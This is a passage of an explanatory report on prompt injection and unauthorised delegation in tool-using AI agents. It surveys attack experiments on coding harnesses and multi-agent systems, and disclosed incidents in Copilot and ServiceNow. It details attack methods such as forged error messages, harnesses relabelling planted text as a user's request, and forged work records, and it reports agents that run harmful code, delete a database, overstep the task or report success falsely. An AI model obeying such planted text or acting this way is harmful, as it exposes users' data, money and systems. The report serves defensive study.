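# Injected delegation in tool-using AI agents: how planted text obtains authority, and how runtime monitors try to stop it

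## Tool-using agents, authority and delegation: the background

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. These agents read mailboxes, move money and edit shared documents, so they take in a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as e-mails from strangers, web pages and invoices. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to give it orders. Injected delegation happens when an agent follows such an order by using a tool, handing a task to another agent or widening its own permissions, without authorization from anyone entitled to give it.

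### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, count six steps in the loop, two of them optional (fetching reference documents, and reasoning in writing before acting). The other four run as follows:

1. The harness builds the input from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
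2. The model reads the input and proposes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as "send e-mail" with a recipient and a body.
3. The harness runs the call against a real mailbox, bank interface or file system.
4. The harness adds the result to the input as text, and the loop starts again.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for the project's tests to be run, the model proposes the command, the output shows a failed test, and the model begins to look for the cause. The order of these steps depended on what the model read along the way and was not set in advance.

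Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the same point as a formula:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent samples an action $a_t$ from the model $f$, given the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory $M_t$. If the agent opens a web page at step 2, the page stays in the record and can affect every later action in the task. If the agent saves some of the page to memory, that text can affect later tasks too.

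### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives all of this input as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. The harness labels each message as system, user, assistant or tool, and special markers in the sequence show where each one begins. These markers are also tokens, so they influence the model's prediction of what comes next but do not prevent it from acting on the words after a "tool" marker.

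Programmers have largely fixed a similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database executes it. They use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

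Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. The attacker can put the instructions on a web page that a search may retrieve, or e-mail them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. The text can be invisible to people, and a short planted line can direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

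Model developers have tried to restore the missing separation by training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its day to an operating system that runs every program with full rights, and proposed that a model should defer to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict. OpenAI has since built the idea into the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave: according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and higher levels win. He and colleagues reduce the schemes of several providers to three instruction levels:

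- The tool level holds whatever comes back from tools: files, web pages, command output. By default such text has no right to direct the model.
- The user level holds the user's messages and any task that the harness presents as a user's request.
- The system level holds the operator's standing instructions, which can constrain what a user may ask for.

Researchers are still refining the scheme. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. A trained model only tends to respect the levels, which is a weaker safeguard than a rule that software enforces. The ranking also depends on correct labels, which the harness assigns. When one agent hands a task to another, the harness may present the task as a user message although no user wrote it, and in the attack experiments the distinction between levels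 is lost at this step.

### Authority and its transfer

A planted instruction can only do as much harm as the agent has power to do. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) bases its defence on this limit, since an agent that cannot send anything outside cannot leak a document, whatever text it reads. An agent's authority consists of its credentials, the tools it can call and the sinks it can reach. A sink is an operation through which data or effects leave the agent, such as sending mail or paying money.

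An agent's authority is usually wider than its mandate, which is what the user's request and the operator's policy entitle it to do in the current task. For example, an assistant with access to a bank account can pay anyone, even if the user has asked it to pay only one supplier. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes the control that determines which tools an agent is offered from the control that determines whether a particular call, with its specific amount and destination, is allowed in the session. Developers often treat the two as one. If a system has only the first control, a model that can issue refunds can issue any refund, and whoever writes the text that steers the model in effect chooses the recipient.

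Delegation means passing on a task together with some of the authority to carry it out. An agent may delegate to a tool or to a later run of itself, as when it schedules a job for the next morning. Often it delegates to a subagent, which is a second agent that it starts. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on designing rockets with agents, describes how subagents work in common coding harnesses. Each subagent has its own system prompt, set of tools and conversation record, and the parent receives only a summary of its final answer. The parent therefore sees little of what the subagent read or did.

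Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. The agent passes the formatting to a worker. A clause planted in the contract contains an instruction for whoever reads it to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. Data leaks if the worker can reach that address. Authority grows if the worker can start a helper with more tools than it has. If the user cancels the job but the worker's access stays live, the worker can still act on lapsed permission. Tran-Truong and colleagues trace all three failures to delegation without attenuation. Attenuation is the rule that a delegate receives no more authority than its delegator holds. The formatting worker needs the text and a way to return it to the user, but doesn't need the open internet.

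Muruaga points out that existing login and access standards can record a chain of parties, each acting on behalf of the one before, but do not determine a narrower set of permissions for each step.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) named the underlying computer security problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a "nearly true" story about a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that customers used to translate their code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

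The compiler had permission to write to that file and the customer did not, but the compiler had no way to tell that it was using its permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". He rejects the obvious patches. Checking for the billing file by name fails because other files are sensitive too, and barring the whole directory fails because somebody may have a legitimate reason to write there. He proposes using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output, so whoever chose a file would also have to provide the permission to write to it.

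An agent is the same kind of deputy but is easier to confuse, because the sender of an e-mail can give it a plan in plain English, whereas Hardy's customer could supply only a file name. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and he trusts conventional software that limits what the system can do more than attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. He endorses a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive for an agent that reads strangers' mail, but much less so for one whose job is to act on a stranger's document.

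### Injected delegation

Injected delegation is a delegation or use of authority that originates in untrusted content and exceeds the mandate. Both conditions are necessary. If a user tells an agent to follow the installation steps in a downloaded file, for example, the steps come from an outsider but the user has authorised them. Siu and colleagues include the same two conditions in their definition of indirect prompt injection: the instruction comes from an unauthorised source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In their example, the same instruction to delete a particular file can be routine tidying or sabotage. They argue that definitions that treat every instruction inside a document as an attack will produce defences that block legitimate work. However, the limits of a mandate are often vague. Someone who writes "deal with this e-mail" has authorised some of what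 the e-mail requests without specifying how much.

"Injected delegation" is not a settled term. Related work refers to confused-deputy failures (Mellafe Zuvic), instruction privilege escalation (He and colleagues), hijacking the agent's control flow (Wang and colleagues) and injected calls (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, 2026). These labels overlap but are not synonyms. For example, if a planted line persuades an assistant to send an e-mail itself, that is a confused deputy, but it is not instruction privilege escalation in He and colleagues' sense, which requires the harness to move the text to a higher instruction level.

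Agents also exceed their mandates with no outsider involved. An agent that cannot finish a task may set itself a new subgoal, such as obtaining a password. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the authorisation of such subgoals as a separate problem. The difference matters for runtime flow monitors, which check actions, handoffs and data movements from outside the model while an agent works. A monitor that checks only for the influence of untrusted text will miss the agent's own overreach. One that compares each action with a list of permissions may stop unauthorised actions from either source, but without being able to tell which source they came from.

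### The invoice

In an invented case that will serve as a common example, a user tells an assistant, "Pay this invoice from our supplier and file it." The assistant can read files, make payments, save documents and pass tasks to other agents, including a mail agent with access to the user's mailbox. The invoice gives an amount and an account number, followed by a paragraph stating that, to complete processing, the mail agent must collect all recent correspondence about payments and forward it to an address at the supplier's "audit department".

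The assistant opens the invoice, and the paragraph enters its input at the tool level. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it proposes a handoff, and the harness starts the mail agent. The mail agent receives what looks like an ordinary assignment from another agent, searches the mailbox and sends the results. Each call is of a type these agents make every day. A monitor could intervene at the handoff, the search or the sending of the mail, with different information available at each point.

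The assistant cannot ignore the invoice, because it needs the amount and the account number, which are on the same untrusted page as the planted paragraph. Willison and Bista's rule, strictly applied, would prevent the assistant from paying, since a supplier has no right to move the user's money. A false account number would be harder to catch than the planted paragraph, because the document would contain no instruction and the assistant would make the kind of payment the user requested, but to the wrong party.

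### Rates and the AgentDojo benchmark

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a monitor flags. Researchers count it per call or per run (one complete attempt at a task). If a monitor flags one of ten malicious calls in a run, its detection rate is 10% by call and 100% by run. The false-blocking rate is the share of legitimate calls or runs that a monitor stops, or would have stopped in studies that use recorded runs. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counts how often its rules fire on recordings of legitimate runs, but does not rerun the agent to check whether the user's task would have failed.

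Attacks may be rare in ordinary use, in which case even a monitor with a low false-blocking rate can block more honest runs than attacks. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 contain an attack, and that a monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of honest runs. It detects 9 attacks and blocks about 50 honest runs.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Some authors count differently. Mellafe Zuvic, for example, counts the model's attempts to make a forbidden call, whether or not they would have had any effect. Task completion is the share of the users' own tasks that the agent finishes. A defence that blocks everything reduces both rates to zero.

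Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure attack success and task completion together. It has four suites: Workspace (e-mail, calendar and cloud drive), Slack (a messaging service), Travel and Banking. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, and injected tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text in places where outsiders could plausibly write, and pairs every user task with every injected task in the same suite. Banking's 16 user tasks and 9 injected tasks make 144 cases, and the four suites together had 629 in the first version. Muruaga, two years later, counts 949, so percentages from different papers may be based on different numbers of cases.

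After each run, ordinary program code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes and, for the user's task, the agent's answer, then records two results. "Utility" records whether the agent completed the user's task. The "security" label is easy to misread. Kekatos and colleagues explain that in the published recordings, "true" means the injected task succeeded. A low attack success rate may also reflect a model's inability to carry out the injected task rather than good judgement. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as they did at the user's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also sets the injected tasks as ordinary requests, to check whether an agent can carry them out at all.

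Wang and colleagues object more broadly that most tasks in existing benchmarks are fully specified in the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever it reads. AgentDojo's bill-paying task is closer to the invoice case, because the agent has to open the file to find out whom to pay.

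## Attack experiments: how planted text becomes a delegated order

A planted paragraph has no effect until an agent acts on it, or until a harness passes it to another agent that does. It can lead to an unauthorised action in at least six ways, and the invoice case can illustrate all of them.

### Six routes

- Planted text can steer an argument of a call that the task needs anyway. The assistant makes the payment the user asked for, but takes the account number from the attacker.
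- It can prompt a call that the task did not need. Having paid the invoice, the assistant also copies the user's files to a shared folder.
- The assistant can pass the text to a subagent. The harness gives the subagent its task as a user message, so the invoice's paragraph arrives with the rank of a request from the user.
- The assistant can store the text as a persistent goal, which the harness sends back to the agent turn after turn, or as a scheduled task, which the harness delivers at a set time. It returns as a user message, possibly long after anyone remembers the invoice.
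- The text can end up in configuration that the harness loads at the system level, such as the definition of a custom subagent. It then affects later sessions, including those that have nothing to do with invoices.
- A subagent can draw in work outside its assigned scope. If an agent that formats documents persuades the assistant to route payments through it, it gains a say over the user's money without having a payment tool.

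Whether planted text can steer arguments or trigger unnecessary calls depends only on the model, because the text stays at the tool level, where developers have trained the model to distrust it. With subagents, goals, scheduled tasks and configuration, the harness can also fail by giving the text a higher rank when it builds a new input. He and colleagues describe this as instruction privilege escalation. A subagent that attracts extra work doesn't need a higher rank, since it only has to convince the agent that supervises it.

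### False status reports in the systems of 2025

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) gave an early demonstration that handoffs are a weakness of their own in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They attacked AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks in which several agents share a job. In most of the set-ups, an agent called the orchestrator decides which agent acts next, based on the status reports and error messages that the others send back.

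The attack exploited those reports. A web page or file contained text that imitated an error message and suggested running the file as a program to fix the error. The agent that read the file passed the message on, as it would a real error, and the orchestrator sent the file to the agent that runs code. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

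They ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. Averaged over models, a malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Three older injection templates, which simply told the agent what to do, almost never worked. The contrast was clearest with GPT-4o, one of the four models, which refused 72% of the time and never completed the attack when the user asked it outright to run such code. When the request came through the false error message, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of runs.

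Some individual runs are more informative than the averages. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but then reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator did not look at the warnings and told the coding agent to run the code. After describing a harmless file, one AutoGen system explored the directory unprompted, found one of the attack files and ran it.

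These rates are out of date. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all long superseded, and left the frameworks nearly unmodified. The structural point is less dated, because an orchestrator still has to act on reports from other agents without seeing what those agents read.

### Instruction privilege escalation

He and colleagues examined movement in the opposite direction, from a parent agent to the subagent it starts. In their August 2026 experiments, six coding harnesses had the same ordinary job of setting up and launching a small to-do application from a repository, a project's folder of code and documents. The attacker controlled files in the repository but not the user's request, the harness or its permissions.

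The attacker had 13 objectives. Four targeted confidentiality, such as stealing a service's access key, and three targeted integrity, such as routing the developer's code traffic through an outside server. Four targeted availability, such as deleting the application's database, and two gave the attacker remote control of the machine. He and colleagues left the harmful code in readable Python so that disguised code could not explain an attack's success.

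In the baseline, the planted text stayed at the tool level, and the researchers tried three known methods with up to ten attempts each. The first presented the harmful step as a required security check, the second imitated the model's own reasoning, and the third imitated the markers that open a user's message. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three on every objective. Qwen Code and OpenCode each failed on one objective, when attacked with the false security check. Gemini CLI was much weaker, and the three methods achieved 7, 4 and 3 objectives against it, respectively.

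In the escalation test, the repository's text led the main agent to delegate the harmful step, and the harness passed that step to the subagent as a user message. With the same limit of ten attempts, the attack achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses. The table gives the results with unrestricted execution.

| Harness and model | Tool level: objectives reached, best method | Tool to user: success per attempt | Tool to system, harmful order in the prompt: objectives reached | Tool to system, harmful code in a separate script: success per attempt |
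|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0/13 | 31.7% | 0/13 | 86.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0/13 | 100% | 7/13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7/13 | 61.7% | 8/13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1/13 | 61.7% | 11/13 | 65.0% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0/13 | 64.9% | 7/13 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1/13 | 72.5% | 13/13 | 86.7% |

He and colleagues report a mean success rate of 97.3% for tool-to-user escalation, but this counts only runs in which the planted text had already reached the subagent as a user message. The mean covers nine configurations: the six in the table, and three of the same harnesses with an automatic permission reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks proposed actions. The mean per-attempt rate over the same nine is about 65%. The samples are also small. Claude Code's 31.7% is 13 successes in 41 attempts, and Codex's 100% is 13 in 13.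 Comparisons between harnesses are rough because the researchers used subtler text for Claude Code, which tended to scrutinise explicit orders to delegate. On the three harnesses that offer a permission reviewer, the attacks achieved every objective even with it turned on. Sometimes the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the planted task as the user's approval.

#### Lost provenance or a gullible model?

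The baseline is strong evidence that these models don't believe whatever they read. Text that imitated a user message failed on every harness except Gemini CLI, and Kimi's model identified the imitation markers as the trick. When the harness itself turned the planted text into a user message, the attack succeeded almost every time. The subagent had no forgery to detect, because the user label was real and the message carried no record of where its text came from.

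In a paired case with Codex, the main agent read a planted request to start a server, inspected the server's code, saw that it would accept arbitrary commands from outside, and declined to start it. When the main agent instead delegated the request, a subagent running the same model started the server. In another run, a Claude Code subagent executed a script that deleted the application's database, and only then warned the user about the deletion and asked whether it was intended. The subagent could evidently recognise the harm, but it treated the order as the user's decision.

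The model is partly at fault, because the attack works only if the main agent accepts an untrusted file's suggestion to delegate. In most of the Claude Code attempts, it did not. Delegation also removes context as well as changing the label. The subagent gets a short command without the surrounding documents, so it has less reason to be suspicious and less material to inspect. He and colleagues' results show that provenance is lost at the handoff and that models then behave as if the user had given the command. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the label and how much from the missing context. A sharper test would give the subagent the same command with a note of where it came from, but they report no such run.

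#### Goals, schedules and configuration

A harness can also rebuild an input without using subagents. He and colleagues tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and persistent goals in Codex. The attacks reached all 13 objectives in all four combinations. Scheduled tasks are harder to trace because the agent can act hours or days after reading the planted text.

The paper proposes no fix, but its comparison of harnesses points to two possible defenses. Qwen Code reminds the agent that a stored goal exists and makes it fetch the text through a tool call, rather than pasting the text back into the input, so the text comes back at the tool level. Qwen Code also lets only the user create a goal, as does the goal plugin tested with Gemini CLI. These ordinary design choices suggest that a harness can support long-running work without giving more authority to whatever the agent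 happened to read. The researchers did not attack these two versions, so it is reasonable to expect them to resist, but their resistance has not been measured.

The attacker escalated to the system level in two stages. First, the attacker used a delegated task to install a custom subagent, whose definition the harness loaded as standing instructions. Later, when the user asked to start the to-do application, the main agent gave the job to this subagent, which altered the application so that launching it also launched the attack.

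The attack's success depended heavily on how openly the standing instructions described the harm. When they spelled it out, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. Claude Code refused in every case, saying that the change had nothing to do with starting the application, while OpenCode with DeepSeek complied in every case. When the instructions only pointed to a separate script, the attack achieved every objective on every harness. Inspecting the script was not among the steps the instructions prescribed, and the models tended not to do it.

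The mean success rate of 80.3% per attempt is for this separate-script version. It appears to exclude the installation stage, for which He and colleagues report separate success rates of 46.2% to 100%. For Claude Code with its permission reviewer, installation succeeded 46.2% of the time and the later stage 76.5%, so a complete attack would succeed in roughly 35% of attempts if the stages are independent. The separate-script result is also weaker evidence about privilege than the delegation result, because the attack succeeds partly by hiding the harm from the model.

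Harnesses can label the same file differently. A project file named AGENTS.md enters at the user level in Codex and at the system level in Kimi and OpenCode. An attacker who can edit that file needs no escalation, and starts with more authority in Kimi and OpenCode than in Codex. He et al. excluded this shortcut by requiring every attack to begin at the tool level.

### How subagents win work from their supervisors

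A subagent can also persuade a supervising agent to give authority away. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how easily this happens. Both assume an untrustworthy subagent is in the system from the start, which is a stronger assumption than assuming only a planted paragraph. This assumption fits systems that combine agents from different companies, and systems where planted text has already taken over an agent.

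#### Claims of a larger role

In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a phone assistant that coordinates agents from separate apps. An app's maker may want its agent involved in as many tasks as possible, to gain data or exposure. The researchers simulated a system with one supervisor and nine subagents, each with a fixed list of tools, and assembled 188 tasks, 62 of them adapted from AgentDojo. For each task, they decided which subagents should take part. A request to send Bob a greeting, for example, should involve only the message agent.

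The malicious subagent could attack only while doing a task within its scope. The researchers watched the next two to four tasks, in which it sent no further attack messages. They counted the attack as successful if the supervisor involved the subagent in a task outside its scope, either by consulting it before assigning the work or by handing it the task to pass on to others. Code checked which agents took part, and a language model judged whether the subagent had influenced the assignment.

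When the subagent relied on its own messages, a single attack using Qwen3.8-Flash, a modest model, as the attacker got it into 32% to 73% of later out-of-scope tasks. Of the six supervisors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most resistant and GPT-5.6 Sol the least, so general capability did not protect against the attack. Users might not notice the attack, since with Gemini-3.6-Flash supervising, the subagent got into 58% of the tasks while the share of tasks completed correctly fell by only 3 percentage points. The drop was more noticeable with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11 points.

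Evidence, even forged evidence, usually worked better than assertion. When all agents ran on Gemini-3.6-Flash, a bare claim to a larger role succeeded 16% of the time, and invented records of earlier work raised that to 99%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 1% to 53%. Recommendations from honest subagents that the attacker had misled were also effective, succeeding 70% of the time on Kimi-K3. Pressure was less effective. When accomplices refused to work unless the supervisor went through the attacker, the success rate on Kimi-K3 was 9%.

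Memory made the attacks more effective. The bare claim that succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini-3.6-Flash succeeded every time after three exposures in one continuous sequence. In a 100-task run with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacks stopped at task 63, but the rate of unauthorised participation kept climbing to about 67% near task 80 before it declined. This was a single illustrative run, but the result is what one would expect from a system that writes a subagent's claims into its notes and later treats them as facts.

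Zhang and colleagues tried three defences, with mixed results. Telling the supervisor not to accept claims of authority cut the bare claim's success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 83% to 26%, but had little effect on a subagent that pretended a later request was part of its current task. Forcing all assignments through the supervisor stopped misled peers from putting the attacker in charge of tasks, but the supervisor still consulted the attacker more than 85% of the time. Asking for more reasoning did not help consistently, and on Qwen3.8-Flash it made one attack more successful. Tasks with a successful intrusion took 4.43 more tool calls than the same tasks run without an attack, compared with 0.58 more when the attack failed. This difference may be more useful to designers of monitors than the three defences, but the study did not use it to build a detector.

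#### The name on the label

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler influence on the orchestrator, the information it receives about its subagents' models. Some harnesses show it which model each subagent runs on, whether that model is top-tier or cheaper, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own family. An attacker may be able to falsify this information. The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a poisoned add-on or a web page with planted instructions. In each task, one of four subagents had a private goal that made it dangerous, and the other three worked for the user. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models under three harnesses, in 16 combinations, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

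Reversing the family labels increased how often the orchestrator obtained the dangerous subagent's answer, from 25.9% to 74.6% of tasks. The share of tasks in which that answer governed what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Even this smaller increase may overstate the label's effect, because the mix of underlying models also changes in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print.

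On average across the 16 combinations, orchestrators acted on the dangerous answer in 72.0% of cases in which another subagent had contradicted it, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. But this situation was uncommon. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, they received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks, and the researchers count only 760 runs in which authority persisted after a contradiction. The 72.0% therefore does not estimate how often orchestrators fail overall.

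Among tasks in which all four subagents answered and a contradiction arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, but in 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action had finished, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases, so a monitor that reviews completed runs would be too late in most of these cases.

Mao and colleagues also tested three interventions, using one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements and did best of the three on most measures, but it slightly raised final harm under two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine raised final harm under all three, apparently because a verified label is more persuasive but does not show whether the subagent's advice is sound. Requiring a check before any change to the workspace helped under two harnesses but worsened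 six of eight measures under OpenClaw, where few of the subagents' safer answers reached the orchestrator. None of the interventions lowered final harm under every harness. A language model did all the scoring, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 96 runs was fair but imperfect.

### Current models' resistance to planted text

Developers' own tests show that the newest models are much harder to hijack directly. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes across 129 browser scenarios. Comparing that zero with the 31.5% is fair only if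 Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without those safeguards.

A broader test by the security firm Gray Swan allows the attacker 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, with rates of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time, so an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the model.

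OpenAI's results rank its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks using instructions hidden in content that agents process succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. These rates depend on which attacks are tested, and a developer can choose a narrow set. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, the links to outside services.

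In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* date to 9 November 2026.

Apart from the 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat, these figures measure whether an agent obeys planted text it meets in a web page, a connector or other outside content. None of them measures how a subagent behaves when it receives the text as its assigned task. Results from He and colleagues show why this difference matters. In their baseline, no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but after a handoff, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives.

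The Opus 5.5 card also reports a result that may be more relevant to handoffs. In agent tests without production safeguards, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models Anthropic evaluated. When a harness relabels planted text as a user's message, the subagent receives what looks like a malicious user request, and resistance to injection no longer applies. A model could therefore improve on injection tests while becoming easier to exploit through a subagent. The card does not show that this has happened, but developers could check by running their existing injection tests across a handoff.

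### Attack frequency and later fixes

In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the attack, so the results estimate how often an attack works once it has reached the agent, not how many real invoices, repositories or subagents carry one. Zhang and colleagues say that their findings do not establish how common the risk is in deployed systems. Public competitions have the same limit. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government AI institutes, report on a large competition in indirect prompt injection, but its participants came to attack. The harm depends on how often attacks are planted as well as how often they work, and even one that works once in a thousand tries is serious for a company that reads a million e-mails from strangers. Records of real incidents are a better source on frequency, though they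 also have gaps.

The results are also specific to the software versions tested. He and colleagues tested Claude Code 2.1.210 and Codex 0.138.0, among others, and do not report repeating the tests after a fix. An update that changes how a harness labels delegated tasks might close the route without any change to the model. Anthropic had already released Opus 5 by the time He and colleagues published their results for Opus 4.8, and their experiments do not show whether later models would treat a subagent's orders differently.

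## Incidents and audits: unauthorised handoffs in deployed systems

In the attack experiments, researchers chose both the planted text and the system that read it. Disclosures about commercial products show that the same weakness exists outside the laboratory. In three cases from 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack and reported it to the vendor, and no victims are known. In two cases from 2026, outsiders carried out real attacks, one leading to an unauthorised software release and the other to the theft of cryptocurrency.

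### Demonstrations by researchers

#### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an outsider could steal that material by sending a single e-mail, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot could retrieve the e-mail along with genuine documents when the employee later asked a question, and the e-mail's text directed the model to the most sensitive information in its input.

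Copilot was using the employee's access, which the sender of the e-mail did not have. Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs found the flaw, calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Copilot handed the data to the employee's web browser without approval. Its answer contained an item that the browser loaded automatically, and the request for that item carried the data to the attacker. Since Copilot never called a tool to send mail or share a file, a monitor that checked only such calls would have missed the leak.

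The e-mail got past Microsoft's existing classifier for injected instructions because it read like instructions to a human employee. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers didn't need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, also records no exploitation, but its source is Aim Labs, so it is not independent confirmation.

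#### Recruitment of a second agent in ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT requests as tickets, which its Now Assist agents can read and update. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, set up an account that could create tickets but not read other users' tickets. He used it to file a ticket and, in the description, told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary. When an administrator had an agent categorise the new ticket, that agent recruited a second one, which could edit records. The restricted text then appeared in Costello's ticket, where his low-privileged account could read it.

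The agents used the administrator's authority because Now Assist agents by default have the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. The administrator had asked for a ticket to be categorised and had not approved recruiting another agent. ServiceNow's defaults allowed the recruitment because agents published to the same channel join one team, where they can discover each other. In other tests, Costello sent data out by e-mail and got an agent to give a user the administrator role.

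ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. In its November coverage of the disclosure, The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Customers therefore have to prevent its misuse themselves, for instance by requiring human approval for powerful tools and by putting agents with different duties in separate teams. Costello reports no victims. His employer, AppOmni, had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a monitoring product for Now Assist on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). However, ServiceNow's reply supports his account of how the agents behave.

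#### One coding assistant rewriting another's settings

Some developers use two coding assistants on the same project. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, which Johann Rehberger published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, shows how an attacker can use one to compromise the other. Text planted in material that GitHub Copilot reads makes it add a malicious server to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads those settings and runs the attacker's code with whatever access it has on the developer's machine.

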